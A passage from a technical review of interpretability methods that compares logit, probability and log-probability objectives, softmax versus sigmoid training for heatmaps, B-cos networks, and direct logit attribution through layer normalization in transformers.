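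The theory requires ε₁ and ε₂ to be equal, but Nguyen and colleagues found that separate values worked better. In one version they used 0.00001 and 1. The argument therefore supports the form of the class term more than the procedure as a whole. They report that the log-probability worked well, but they used only that score in their experiments.

Li, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *A cost-effective method for improving and re-purposing large, pre-trained GANs*, also maximized the log-probability, averaged over many random pictures from the generator BigGAN. They wanted to repair BigGAN, which produced unrecognizable patterns for "window screen" and nearly identical pictures for some other classes. They changed only the 128 numbers that specify which class the generator draws. A separate classifier then recognized 70% of the window screens, up from 56%. In a survey of 52 people covering 50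 classes, respondents rated the new pictures as more varied than BigGAN's own and about equally realistic.

Li and colleagues didn't test logits, but they tried four classifiers and saw no substantial differences between the resulting pictures. The similarity is convenient for repairing a generator but a bad sign for explaining a classifier, because pictures that look alike for four networks can reveal little about any one of them.

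### Measured comparisons

*DAM* (Tan, 2024) compared all three scores on a classifier of 3D objects, each represented by 1,024 points in space. A diffusion model generated objects by starting from random noise and removing it step by step, with the gradient of the score steering each step. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) measures how far the generated objects are from real ones in a network's internal features. The modified inception score has a minimum of 1 and rises as the classifier's predictions for pairs of objects differ more.

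| Score maximized | Classified as intended | Modified inception score | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 99.0% | 1.049 | 0.049 |
| Probability | 99.7% | 1.134 | 0.011 |
| Log-probability | 61.5% | 1.781 | 0.009 |

Tan concludes that the log-probability is clearly best, although the classifier assigned almost four in ten of the log-probability's objects to the wrong class. These errors may partly explain the high inception score. If 99% of the logit's objects land in the intended class, a score near 1 makes sense only if each pair comes from the same class. Misclassified objects would then make the predictions within a pair differ and raise the score.

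The FID is better evidence. By this measure, both scores that include the rival classes gave more realistic objects than the logit did. In Tan's examples, the logit produced more stray points, but the probability produced malformed shapes. The generator also receives the class label, so it may produce a recognizable chair without much help from the classifier.

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Elucidating The Design Space of Classifier-Guided Diffusion Generation*, got a result that points the other way. They steered a diffusion model for ImageNet pictures with the score

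z_c − log Σ_i exp(τ · z_i).

At τ = 1, the score is the log-probability. Lowering τ weakens the influence of the other classes, and at τ = 0 only the logit and a constant remain. The FID improved from 6.20 at τ = 1 to 5.27 at τ = 0.5, and was 5.30 at τ = 0.3. With the log-probability, the classifier's gradient faded over the last 50 of 250 steps, as expected, because the slope of the log-probability shrinks when the network becomes confident. At τ = 0.5, the gradient still showed the outline of the dog in the paper's example during those steps.

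The improvement reintroduces part of the arbitrary shift. Adding a function g of the image to every logit changes this score by (1 − τ) · g, which is g/2 at the best setting. In Ma and colleagues' networks, the level shared by all the logits evidently improved the pictures, but this may not hold for another classifier with the same probabilities.

Classes that form round, equally wide clouds of points illustrate the benefit of maximizing the logit instead of the log-probability. If the logit is the true log-density of a class, its gradient points toward the centre of that class's cloud and is zero there. The gradient of the log-probability is the centre of the class minus the probability-weighted mean of all the centres, the same formula as in the linear example. This gradient isn't zero at the centre of the class, so the search continues past it, away from the other classes and into regions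 with hardly any real images. For a husky class, maximizing the logit would give a typical husky, while maximizing the log-probability would give an exaggerated one.

Both experiments mainly measure how realistic the images are, which matters more for generating pictures than for explaining a classifier. The two aims can conflict. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with MAgnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) reports that settings that produced more plausible images reached lower logits.

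### Peaks of an implicit density

The idea that maximizing the husky logit leads to a typical husky depends on reading the logit as a log-density. Maximizing it is then a search for peaks in the classifier's implicit density. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that images found this way may be of limited use for understanding how the network tells classes apart. A typical husky has four legs and fur, whether or not these features help to distinguish it from a wolf.

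The trade-off between logits and plausibility suggests that the implicit density is often poor, since the peaks of a good density should look like real photographs. The images Zhu and Cangelosi made to fool classifiers also suggest this. They started from a real photograph and raised the logit of a wrong class, changing each pixel by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. These changes made a ResNet classify a ladybug as a monarch butterfly. The butterfly's probability rose along with its logit, so switching to probabilities doesn't remove the problem.

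In Srinivas and Fleuret's networks, the training penalties changed how recognizable the generated images were far more than they changed accuracy on real photographs. Someone comparing only the images would therefore greatly overestimate how differently the networks classify.

The images can still help researchers decide what to test. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes a search for pictures that make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch". The search produced branches without birds, which alone could have reflected a quirk of the generator. The researchers then erased the bird from a real photograph of one on a branch. The network still produced a caption that included a bird, which confirmed that it relied on the branch.

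### Models altered to mislead the search

In *Adversarial Attacks on the Interpretation of Neuron Activation Maximization*, Nanfack, Fulleringer and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several ImageNet classifiers with a loss that rewarded both changing the images that most activate their units and preserving the classifiers' performance. The attack succeeded on several networks. For the logits of a final linear layer, an attacker could do both without fine-tuning, by adding the same vector to every class's weights.

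Maximizing the log-probability protects against the added vector but not necessarily against fine-tuning. Performance tests use real photographs, but the search for a maximizing input quickly moves to images that don't resemble photographs. A fine-tuned network could therefore keep its probabilities on every test photograph and still assign very different ones to these synthetic images.

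## Training class scores without softmax

A logit's common level is arbitrary because the softmax loss ignores it. Engineers can instead train a classifier with a loss that depends on the level. The usual choice replaces softmax with a separate sigmoid for each class,

σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)),

which turns one logit into one probability between 0 and 1. A husky logit of 2 gives a probability of 0.881 whatever the wolf logit is, and a logit of zero gives exactly one half. The loss for this arrangement is binary cross-entropy. It treats every class as its own yes-or-no question and adds up the penalties for wrong answers. If c is the correct class,

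L = −log σ(z_c) − Σ_{i≠c} log(1 − σ(z_i)).

### Why a common shift now costs something

The slope of this loss with respect to the logit of class i is σ(z_i) − q_i, where q_i is again 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. If all logits move together, the slopes add up to

Σ_i σ(z_i) − 1.

The corresponding sum is always zero with softmax, but here it is zero only when the sigmoid probabilities add up to one. The table shows the effect of shifting the logits 2, 1 and 0 for a photograph labeled "husky".

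| Added to every logit | Sigmoid probabilities (husky, wolf, cat) | Binary cross-entropy | Softmax loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.953, 0.881, 0.731 | 3.49 | 0.41 |
| 0 | 0.881, 0.731, 0.500 | 2.13 | 0.41 |
| −1.8 | 0.550, 0.310, 0.142 | 1.12 | 0.41 |
| −10 | 0.0003, 0.0001, 0.00005 | 8.00 | 0.41 |

Each sigmoid probability determines its logit, so two sigmoid classifiers that give the same probabilities for every image also have the same logits. Nobody can therefore tamper with a gradient heatmap by adding a corner detector to every class without also changing the predictions.

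Li, Xiao and Shen (2025), in *BCE vs. CE in Deep Feature Learning*, analysed an idealized classifier with the same number of training images in each class. The bias shared by all classes can take any value under softmax unless weight decay acts on it, but has exactly one best value under binary cross-entropy. Without weight decay on the biases, their equation for this value reduces to the condition above that the sigmoid probabilities sum to one.

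A logit of 0 means even odds, not an absence of evidence. With no information except that an image shows one of 1,000 equally common classes, a classifier should give each class a probability of 0.001, which is a logit of −6.9. A logit of −3 therefore reflects strong evidence for the class, even though the probability is still only about 0.05.

### What counts as "not a husky"

Binary cross-entropy doesn't guarantee that a sigmoid logit measures absolute evidence for its class. When every training image shows exactly one class, this loss is lowest if each sigmoid outputs the true probability of its class given the image. The husky logit then equals the husky log-odds computed from an ideal softmax classifier's output. If the true probabilities for the photograph are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the ideal sigmoid logits are 0.69, −1.13 and −2.31.

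The husky logit compares huskies with whatever else was in the training set. Suppose a long muzzle is visible in 80% of husky and wolf photographs and 10% of cat photographs, and the classifier has no other evidence. If all the other animals are cats, seeing the muzzle raises the ideal husky logit by log(0.8/0.1) = 2.08. If half of them are wolves, it raises the logit by 0.58, and if nine tenths are wolves, by 0.09. Böhle, Singh and colleagues show the same dependence for a linear classifier trained with binary cross-entropy in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers* (2023). They kept one cluster of points fixed and moved the others, and the best weights for the fixed cluster changed considerably.

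The picture of the lorry is a harder case because a training set with one label per image contains no picture for which every answer is "no". Sigmoids can give all three animals a low probability, which softmax cannot, but the classifier may or may not do so for a lorry. Engineers can add pictures that show none of the classes to the training set, with a target of zero for every class, which would bring the scores closer to absolute evidence.

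### Retraining only the last layer

Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, measured how much the choice of loss affects heatmaps. They froze pretrained networks and trained only a new final classifier on ImageNet, once with softmax and once with binary cross-entropy, so the two networks in each pair differed only in their last layer.

They scored the heatmaps with the grid pointing game. Nine photographs of different classes form a 3 × 3 grid, and the network processes the grid as one image. For each class, the score is the share of positive attribution that falls on that class's tile. A heatmap spread evenly over the grid scores 11.1%. They built 500 grids for each model from the photographs that it classified correctly and most confidently.

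To show that softmax leaves this score undetermined, they built two linear classifiers with identical predictions by adding the same vector to every class's weights. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) then produced very different heatmaps for "bighorn", a wild sheep. The grid scores were 65.7% and 11.9%, so one classifier seemed to locate the animal well and the other only about as well as chance.

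The trained classifiers differed nearly as much. These are the LRP scores for ordinary ResNet-50 networks:

| Frozen network | How it was trained | Softmax | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | To recognize altered copies of the same image among other images | 50% | 80% |
| BYOL | To predict another network's output for an altered copy | 48% | 66% |
| DINO | Similar to BYOL, with a cross-entropy loss | 52% | 92% |
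| CLIP | To match images with their captions | 19% | 51% |
| Supervised | To predict ImageNet labels | 9% | 32% |

Accuracy hardly changed, falling by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points for MoCo v2, BYOL and DINO and rising from 75.5% to 75.6% for the supervised network. Grid scores with binary cross-entropy were also better for Integrated Gradients and for LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's responses to altered copies of an image.

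Gairola and colleagues conclude that explanations depend more on how the last layer was trained than on how the rest of the network was trained. The table supports only part of this conclusion. With binary cross-entropy, the supervised network scores 60 points lower than DINO, which is a larger gap than changing the loss produces in any row.

### Transformers and exceptions

For vision transformers, the gains depended on the attribution method. A method that traces relevance back through the attention layers improved from 31% to 43% for DINO, from 34% to 50% for a supervised transformer and from 48% to 52% for MoCo v3. CausalX, which measures the effect of masking parts of the image, improved by 0.7 to 5.3 points. Accuracy changed by −1.2 to +0.4 points.

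Gairola and colleagues also report gains of 0.4 to 4.8 points for attention rollout, which multiplies the attention patterns of successive layers. These gains are puzzling because, as Böhle and colleagues note, rollout gives the same map for every class and doesn't use the final classifier. On a frozen transformer, the maps for the two classifiers should be identical, and the nine shares of a single map always average 11.1%. The gains must come from a variant of the method or from another difference between the runs.

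Grad-CAM and Input times Gradient, which multiplies each pixel by its gradient, showed no consistent improvement on the ordinary self-supervised ResNets. Both improved on the supervised ResNet, Grad-CAM from 16% to 42% and Input times Gradient from 10% to 18%. Gairola and colleagues note that the pixel gradients of ordinary networks are very noisy, and that Grad-CAM is known to highlight backgrounds in self-supervised networks.

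The Grad-CAM result is hard to reconcile with their explanation of the gains. When a linear classifier sits on top of the last feature maps, a Grad-CAM heatmap, before negative values are set to zero, is the sum of those maps weighted by the class's own weights. Adding a vector to every class's weights therefore adds the same pattern to every class's heatmap, so removing that vector should help Grad-CAM as directly as any other method. Something besides the common shift must be affecting the scores.

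### What a grid score measures

A high grid score means that positive attribution falls where a person would expect it, but a faithful explanation has to match what the network does, which may differ. In the bighorn example, the second LRP heatmap scored badly because its logit included contributions from other tiles, though softmax cancelled them. The heatmap may still describe the logit correctly, like the corner heatmap of the altered VGG19. Böhle and colleagues similarly point out that small contributions from the wrong tiles may be faithful and still lower the score.

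The score also ignores negative attributions, so it depends on the zero point, which is itself in question. Suppose the right tile contributes 3 to a logit and one other tile contributes 1, for a score of 75%. Subtracting 1 from both contributions raises the score to 100%, and adding 8 to both lowers it to 55%. Binary cross-entropy pushes 999 of 1,000 logits down on every training image, which may improve the score merely by making weak contributions negative.

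Scoring heatmaps of the softmax classifiers' centred logits would help to separate these possibilities, and centring might close much of the gap. Gairola and colleagues trained the classifiers with Adam and used weight decay only when training whole networks, so nothing pulled the softmax classifiers' common level towards zero. In Li and colleagues' idealized classifier, which has weight decay on its weights, the class weights sum to zero and have the same geometry under both losses. The resulting classifiers differ only in a constant bias, which doesn't affect a gradient heatmap. That analysis assumes features that can adapt freely, unlike those of a frozen network, but it suggests the size of the gap depends on how carefully one trains the softmax classifier.

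Gairola and colleagues' other tests gave weaker results. On ordinary photographs, they measured the share of positive attribution inside the annotated box around the object. For ordinary ResNets, binary cross-entropy did better in 9 of 12 comparisons, with Grad-CAM as the exception. For the DINO transformer, the relevance method that had gained 11.7 points on the grids gained only 0.2 on the photographs, or 1.5 when the object filled less than a quarter of the image. They also deleted the least important pixels first and checked whether the prediction stayed stable, which is closer to a test of faithfulness. In this test, only LRP improved consistently on ordinary ResNets.

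Even a perfect heatmap of the retrained classifier would not explain the original softmax classifier. The two share a frozen network and have similar accuracy, but their last layers weight its features differently, and they can give different predictions for the same image. A hospital that wants to know why its softmax classifier flagged a scan last week learns little from a sigmoid classifier trained today. It could instead centre the logits it already has or compute the log-odds. Gairola and colleagues present their finding mainly as advice for people who have yet to train the last layer, who can follow it with little extra effort.

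### B-cos networks

Some networks use binary cross-entropy as part of a design meant to make explanations unnecessary as a separate step. An ordinary unit multiplies its input x by a list of weights w and adds up the products. A B-cos unit first scales w to length one, giving ŵ, and then multiplies the result by a power of the cosine of the angle between the two:

B-cos(x; w) = ŵᵀx · |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1).

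The output can never exceed the length of the input x, and it reaches that limit only if the weights point in the same direction as x. With B = 2, an input whose cosine with the weights is 0.9 produces 81 times as much output as an input of equal length whose cosine is 0.1. For an ordinary unit, the ratio is 9. Training that rewards large outputs therefore pulls the weights towards the patterns they are supposed to detect. In Böhle and colleagues' example with the fixed cluster, units with a high B ended up with the same weights wherever the other points were, so the design can make the weights depend less on negative examples.

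If the network has no bias terms, its output for any given image equals a single matrix W(x) times the image. The products of the husky row of W(x) with the pixels therefore add up exactly to the network's husky output. However, this calculation treats the cosine factors as constants, although they change with the image.

*B-cos Networks* (2022), which introduced the design, uses binary cross-entropy because it directly rewards a large output for the correct class, whereas softmax rewards only a lead over the other classes. Böhle and colleagues also add a fixed bias of log(1/(C − 1)) to the output for each of C classes, so that an output of zero, meaning no evidence for the class, corresponds to a probability of 1/C instead of 1/2.

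Yet the new loss did not remove the common level from the heatmaps. In some networks with normalization layers, Böhle and colleagues found that the edges of the image made large positive contributions to every class, whatever the image showed. The networks then used the object to lower the scores of the wrong classes. Binary cross-entropy constrains the total for each class but not how that total is divided among regions, so a positive contribution from the edges can cancel a negative one from the object. When Böhle and colleagues subtracted the mean logit, the edges disappeared from the heatmaps and the objects reappeared.

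They preferred to change the training. With a target of 1/C instead of zero for the absent classes, the best output for those classes is exactly zero, so training does not push the network to collect evidence against them. The heatmaps of the retrained networks concentrated on the objects. A B-cos ResNet-50 reached 75.9% accuracy on ImageNet, 0.2 points below the ordinary version. Its grid score was 90.2%, and Integrated Gradients scored 32.7 points lower on the same network. Some designs lost more accuracy, with a drop of 5 points for a small ConvNeXt and 10.3 points for the smallest vision transformer.

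When Gairola and colleagues trained a new final classifier on a supervised B-cos ResNet-50, the model's built-in explanations had a grid score of 15% with softmax and 87% with binary cross-entropy. Replacing the linear classifier with two or three B-cos layers usually raised both accuracy and grid scores further. Adding ordinary layers instead raised accuracy but often lowered the grid scores.

In *B-cosification*, Arya, Rao and colleagues (2024) convert existing networks to the B-cos design, which avoids training them from scratch. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) extends the design to networks that process graphs.

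### Text classifiers and large vocabularies

In *B-cos LM*, Wang, Rao and colleagues (2025) converted BERT and two related language models into B-cos networks that classify whole texts. They compared the two losses directly on hate speech detection, averaging the results over three runs.

| Measure | Binary cross-entropy | Softmax |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 78.64% | 79.00% |
| Fall in probability without the top-ranked words (higher is better) | 59.66 | 49.22 |
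| Fall in probability with only the top-ranked words (lower is better) | −4.89 | −7.91 |
| Positive attribution in the right segment (higher is better) | 77.57% | 79.21% |

The last row is the text version of the grid score, computed on texts made by joining segments from different classes. Softmax scored slightly higher here, but Gairola and colleagues found it 20 to 72 points behind for the built-in explanations of B-cos image networks. The difference might arise because Wang and colleagues trained the whole network rather than only its last layer, or because their task had two classes instead of a thousand. The results in the two rows about probabilities conflict, and they are hard to compare across losses because a more confident model's probability can drop further.

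For a language model with a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens, every position in a text supplies one positive example and 250,623 negative ones, and a uniform guess corresponds to a sigmoid logit of −12.4. In many contexts no token has a probability above one half, so an accurate sigmoid model would give every token a negative logit. "Mary" could be the most likely next word by a wide margin and still have a logit of −1, so a researcher would have to choose a reference point before calling any contribution to that logit positive evidence.

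## Crediting model components through the final layer normalization

A transformer's logits come from the residual stream, the running sum to which every component adds its output. Because the stream is a sum, researchers often ask how much each component contributed to a logit. The final layer normalization complicates the answer because it divides the sum by a number that depends on all the components.

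### Direct logit attribution

The usual method is direct logit attribution. It starts by writing the final residual stream as

r = c_1 + c_2 + … + c_m,

where the terms are the embedding of the current token and the outputs of all the attention heads and MLP layers (the blocks of ordinary neurons that alternate with attention). Let u_t be the unembedding's weights for token t, with the normalization's centring and learned weights merged into them, and let σ be the normalization scale. The logit is then

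z_t = (u_t · c_1)/σ + (u_t · c_2)/σ + … + (u_t · c_m)/σ + constant.

The constant comes from the biases and belongs to no component. Direct logit attribution credits each component with its own term, using σ from the ordinary run of the model. That run provides all the numbers needed, and the credits plus the constant add up exactly to the logit.

These credits depend on the logit's arbitrary zero point. Rushing and Nanda therefore centre the logits in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). Other researchers credit the difference between two logits, using u_Mary − u_John in place of u_Mary. Neither method removes σ, because σ also divides the differences between logits.

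Because the credits must add up, researchers can check whether they have split the stream correctly. OLMo-2 and OLMo-3 normalize the output of each attention and MLP layer before adding it to the stream, so a head's raw output differs from what is added. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), credits based on the raw outputs came to 3.05 times the correct total. Applying each layer's observed scale brought the ratio to 0.9999. Llama 3.1 adds its outputs without normalizing them first, and its ratio was 1.0008 without correction.

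### Removing a component

The direct effect of a component is the amount by which a logit falls when one subtracts the component's output c from the final residual stream and recomputes the normalization:

direct effect of c = z_t(r) − z_t(r − c).

A stream with two coordinates shows how a component's direct effect differs from its direct logit attribution. Suppose the normalization divides the stream by its length, and the logit is the first coordinate of the result. Component a writes (3, 0) and component b writes (0, 4), so the stream is (3, 4), its length is 5 and the logit is 0.6. Direct logit attribution freezes the scale at 5, so a gets a credit of 3/5 = 0.6 and b gets 0. But removing b leaves (3, 0), whose length is 3, and the logit rises to 1. The direct effect of b is therefore 0.6 − 1 = −0.4.

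Direct logit attribution divides the observed logit among the components. It assigns none to b, because b wrote nothing in the first coordinate. The direct effect of b compares the observed logit with what it would be without b's output in the final sum. Direct effects need not add up to the logit. Here they are 0.6 for a and −0.4 for b, which sum to 0.2.

Suppose the second coordinate is the logit of a competing token, so the original logits are 0.6 and 0.8. Subtracting b's credits, which keeps the scale frozen, predicts logits of 0.6 and 0 after b is removed, while the true logits are 1 and 0. Both pairs rank the tokens the same way because, without biases, dividing all logits by a positive number cannot change their order. However, the predicted probability of the first token is 0.65, and the true probability is 0.73.

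A short formula connects the two measures. Write ℓ for the logit without the constant, d for the component's credit under direct logit attribution, and ρ for the old scale divided by the new one. Removing the component changes the logit from ℓ to ρ(ℓ − d), so

direct effect = d − (ρ − 1)(ℓ − d).

The correction depends on the logit supplied by all the other components, which is usually much larger than d. If the logit is 15 and a head has a credit of 0.3, shrinking the scale by only 2% gives a correction of 0.3, which cancels the credit and makes the direct effect zero.

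Rushing and Nanda derive an equivalent formula. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) applies the same split to any change to the stream, with one term at the original scale and another for the change in scale. Both works use "direct" for the frozen-scale quantity, so readers cannot tell from the term alone which measure a paper used.

### GPT-2 without normalization

Baroni and colleagues removed the normalization instead of choosing how to handle it. In all four GPT-2 models, which have 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, they replaced the divisor in each layer normalization with a fixed number, its average over many tokens. This makes the normalization a linear map. Replacing every divisor at once ruined the models, so they replaced one at a time and briefly trained the model after each replacement on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They started with the normalizations before the MLP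 layers, then replaced those before attention and finally the last one in the model.

A fixed divisor works for all positions in a text only if their residual streams are about equally large. Baroni and colleagues therefore added a term to the loss that penalized differences between the streams' standard deviations. The whole procedure took 300 steps for the smallest model and 800 for the largest.

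The table gives the average loss on texts from another collection, The Pile, excluding texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText. The middle column is for a control model that received the same number of training steps but kept its normalization.

| Model | Original | Trained further | Trained further, normalization removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
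| GPT-2 Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

Removing the normalization raised the loss by between 0.009 and 0.065 compared with the control. An increase of 0.065 means that the typical probability of the correct token falls by about 6%. Training for longer did not close the gap. On the unfiltered Pile, the largest model without normalization had an average loss of 130 but a median loss of 1.09, compared with a median of 1.01 for the original. The average was so high because the model was extremely overconfident on a few sequences.

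Baroni and colleagues then computed both measures for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens. The average difference between the two measures was 49% of the average size of a direct effect (95% confidence interval: 30% to 66%). In the control model it was 58%. Without normalization it was zero, because the two measures are the same calculation when the divisor is constant.

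The 49% figure shows that direct logit attribution is a poor estimate of the direct effect in GPT-2 Small, but the credits could still be a correct account of where the logit came from. Because the figure is a ratio of two averages, we can't tell from it how large the error is for the few heads with large effects, which usually interest researchers most. The correction in the formula contains the logit itself, so measuring the difference between two logits could give a different percentage.

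### Attribution patching

Removing the normalization did not improve attribution patching, a fast approximation to activation patching. Activation patching needs a new run of the model for every component whose clean activation it copies into the corrupted run. Attribution patching estimates all the results from two forward runs and one backward run, by multiplying the change in each activation by the gradient:

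estimated effect = ∇f(a_corrupted) · (a_clean − a_corrupted).

Researchers had suspected that normalization was a major source of error because its gradient is zero in the direction of the residual stream itself, so the estimate misses any change in that direction, even one large enough to matter. Baroni and colleagues tested this on 480 prompts in which GPT-2 Small must choose between two names. They patched the entire residual stream before each layer, where the estimate is known to be especially inaccurate. Compared with the control, the total error per layer rose by an average of 0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082 across layers. Most of the error in this test must therefore come from other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax inside attention and the activation functions of the MLP layers.

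### Whether the copy speaks for the original

The models without normalization allow exact credits, but for a different network. Baroni and colleagues found several changes in the GPT-2 Medium copy. The average entropy of its predictions, a measure of uncertainty, fell from 2.86 to 2.53, so it was more confident. Its confidence also matched its accuracy less well, with a calibration error of 0.034. (The paper gives 0.0019 for the original, but the confidence interval of 0.018 to 0.020 suggests that this should be 0.019.)

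The copy also processes the first token of a text differently. In the original, the length of the residual stream at this position grows from about 500 to 3,600 in one early layer, far more than at other positions. In the copy, it stays between about 300 and 500. The share of attention heads that direct at least 30% of their attention to the first token is also lower, at 45.3% in the copy compared with 55.3% in the original. Neurons that regulate the original's confidence through the normalization scale have no such effect in the copy.

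Baroni and colleagues say that the copies have similar internals to the originals but "should be used with caution" as stand-ins. The copies are competent language models, so they suit research on how such a model can work at all. An exact credit in the copy is weaker evidence about a particular prediction by the original, especially about how confident the original is. The zero error is between two measures within the copy, so it doesn't show whether the copy's heads match the original's.

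### Outputs that later components erase

A component's credit can be misleading even in a network without normalization. Direct logit attribution and the direct effect both use the component's output, which a later component may have cancelled.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found such a case in GELU-4L, a four-layer language model. They used the ratio (a · b)/‖b‖² to measure how much of a head's output b is present in a vector a. For one head in the first layer, the residual stream's ratio was about 1 after the head wrote its output, stayed there through the second layer, and fell to 0.12 in the third. Six of the third layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically erased about 91% of the first-layer head's output.

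The six heads erased the first head's output in response to reading it. When Janiak and colleagues subtracted that output from the information the six heads copy, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The credits also tended to cancel. Across 30 text samples, the first head's contribution to the difference between the two highest logits had a correlation of −0.70 with the part of the erasing heads' contribution that came from reading the first head's output.

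They also wrote four prompts for which the first head seemed important. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model rates "bottom" as more likely than "top", and direct logit attribution gives the head substantial credit for this. But the head's credit stayed the same when the researchers fed it unrelated text instead, so the credit could not have come from the head using the mention of "top". The four heads with the highest credits on these prompts lost much of their credit when their input changed, as expected.

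The arithmetic of the credits is correct here. The first head did add to the "bottom" logit, and the later heads subtracted most of what it added. But reading the positive credit alone as a contribution to the answer would be a mistake. Adding up the credits of the writing and erasing heads avoids this, if we know which heads belong together. Janiak and colleagues recommend trying prompts with different correct answers and checking the credits with activation patching. They studied one head in one small model, so the experiment doesn't show how common the problem is.

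### Self-repair

Activation patching and ablation remove or replace a component's output during the run, so later components can respond to the change. Their response often compensates for part of the loss, which researchers call self-repair. Rushing and Nanda measure it by comparing the actual change in a logit with the change in the component's own credit at the original scale. If a head has a credit of 0.5 but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

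Researchers replaced the outputs of individual attention heads with outputs from unrelated text. Averaged over a million tokens, many heads in the later layers of Pythia-1B showed self-repair, though it was seldom complete and varied widely between tokens. Sometimes the correct token's logit rose after the ablation, and some heads showed no clear relation between their assigned credit and the change in the logit.

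Self-repair also occurred for heads in the last layer. In Pythia models, each layer's attention heads and MLP run in parallel, so no other component receives the output of the last layer's heads, and only the final normalization can compensate for them. By the formula above, it does so whenever the stream shrinks, because ρ then exceeds 1 and all the remaining contributions grow.

Rushing and Nanda studied one last-layer head in Pythia-160M on the 2% of tokens where it had the most credit. The normalization scale shrank on 90.7% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with one from unrelated text, on 98.8% when they replaced it with the head's average output, and on all of them when they replaced it with zero. They suggest that when a head strongly supports the correct token, other components do too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the residual stream,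 and removing it shortens that vector.

The effect measured by ablation can then have the wrong sign. Suppose the logit is 15, a head's credit is 0.5, and ablating the head shrinks the scale so that ρ is 1.05. The direct effect is 0.5 − 0.05 · 14.5 = −0.225, so removing a helpful head raises the logit. Rushing and Nanda saw this in another last-layer head when they replaced its output with zero.

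They estimate that the final normalization compensates for about 30% of a head's credit, averaged over many layers. This figure is rough because the ratio was often extreme for individual tokens and they limited it to between 0% and 100%. Elsewhere they give the same 30% as a share of self-repair. The two shares would be equal only if self-repair were complete, and they show it is not.

Erasure explains another part. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Ablating the head also stops the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons often accounted for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, a single neuron compensated for at least 10% of one head's credit in more than 40% of the cases they examined. The neurons involved differed between prompts, and in Pythia-160M no neuron was among the ten most important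 for more than 16% of the tokens.

To limit the effect of normalization, Rushing and Nanda advise researchers to avoid replacing outputs with zero, or to freeze the scale during the ablation. Freezing can change the conclusion considerably. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) tests this on the normalizations inside a 340-million-parameter model, setting the four largest coordinates to zero at the input to every full-attention layer. The average score on four tasks fell from 28.9% to 4.5% with the usual normalization, but only to 15.2% with the scale frozen.

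The results behind this average vary widely by task. On SWDE, freezing the scale brought the score back to 29.7%, close to the original 30.5%, so nearly all the damage came from rescaling the other coordinates. On FDA, the score fell from 38.3% before the deletion to 7.0% even with the scale frozen, so most of the damage came from losing the coordinates themselves. Both results are needed to separate the two causes.

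### Gradients through a scale-invariant layer

Methods that trace a logit back to the words of a prompt must pass through every normalization in the network. At each one, gradient times input assigns credits that add up to zero, because the gradient is perpendicular to the centred input. In the example with the stream (3, 4), the derivatives are 0.128 and −0.096, so component a gets 0.384 and b gets −0.384, which sum to zero even though the logit is 0.6.

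Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, work out the exact loss when the normalization includes the small constant ε. If R stands for the credit of an entry before (x) or after (y) the normalization, then

Σ R(x_i) = ε/(ε + variance of x) · Σ R(y_j).

When the variance is 1 and ε = 10⁻⁶, only a millionth of the credit passes through the layer normalization. In one model that classified handwritten digits, the credits should have summed to the output, but their sum was almost anticorrelated with it.

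Ali and colleagues solve this by treating the scale as a constant during the backward pass. In code, this takes one extra command in each normalization that makes the software ignore the derivative of the divisor, and it does not change the predictions. In the example, a then gets 3 · (1/5) = 0.6 and b gets 0, so for the final normalization the rule gives the same credits as direct logit attribution. Ali and colleagues also treat the attention weights as constants, for a similar reason.

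To test the credits, they started with an empty text or graph and added the original words or nodes in order of credit, measuring the probability of the correct class along the way. The table gives the area under the resulting curve, which is higher when the most useful parts come first.

| Treated as constant | Film reviews (IMDB) | Film reviews (SST-2) | Emotions in tweets | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
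| Nothing | 0.920 | 0.847 | 0.652 | 0.646 |
| Attention weights | 0.911 | 0.855 | 0.675 | 0.645 |
| Normalization scale | 0.935 | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.702 |
| Both | 0.939 | 0.908 | 0.750 | 0.707 |

Most of the gain came from the normalization rule. It did better than the attention rule on all nine datasets, both in this test and in one that removed the least important parts first. These results matter more than whether the credits add up to the logit, since dividing the logit equally among all the words would also do that.

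*AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi et al., 2024) derives the same rule by approximating the normalization with a straight line at an input of zero. This is a weak justification for using the rule on real inputs, because RMSNorm multiplies each entry by 1/√ε at zero, or 1,000 for ε = 10⁻⁶, but by only about 1 when the input has a root mean square of 1. The factor cancels when the method converts the result into shares, so the derivation supports dividing the credit in proportion but doesn't describe how the layer responds to changes in its input.

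AttnLRP also has its own rules for attention and for the MLP layers. One test on Llama 2 compares the effect of deleting the most important words first with that of deleting the least important words first. On Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.9, Ali and colleagues' method scored 7.9, and plain gradient times input scored 0.2. The two better methods both hold the normalization scale constant, so the gap between them must come from the other rules. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early versions of relevance propagation for transformers had no rule for the MLP layers.

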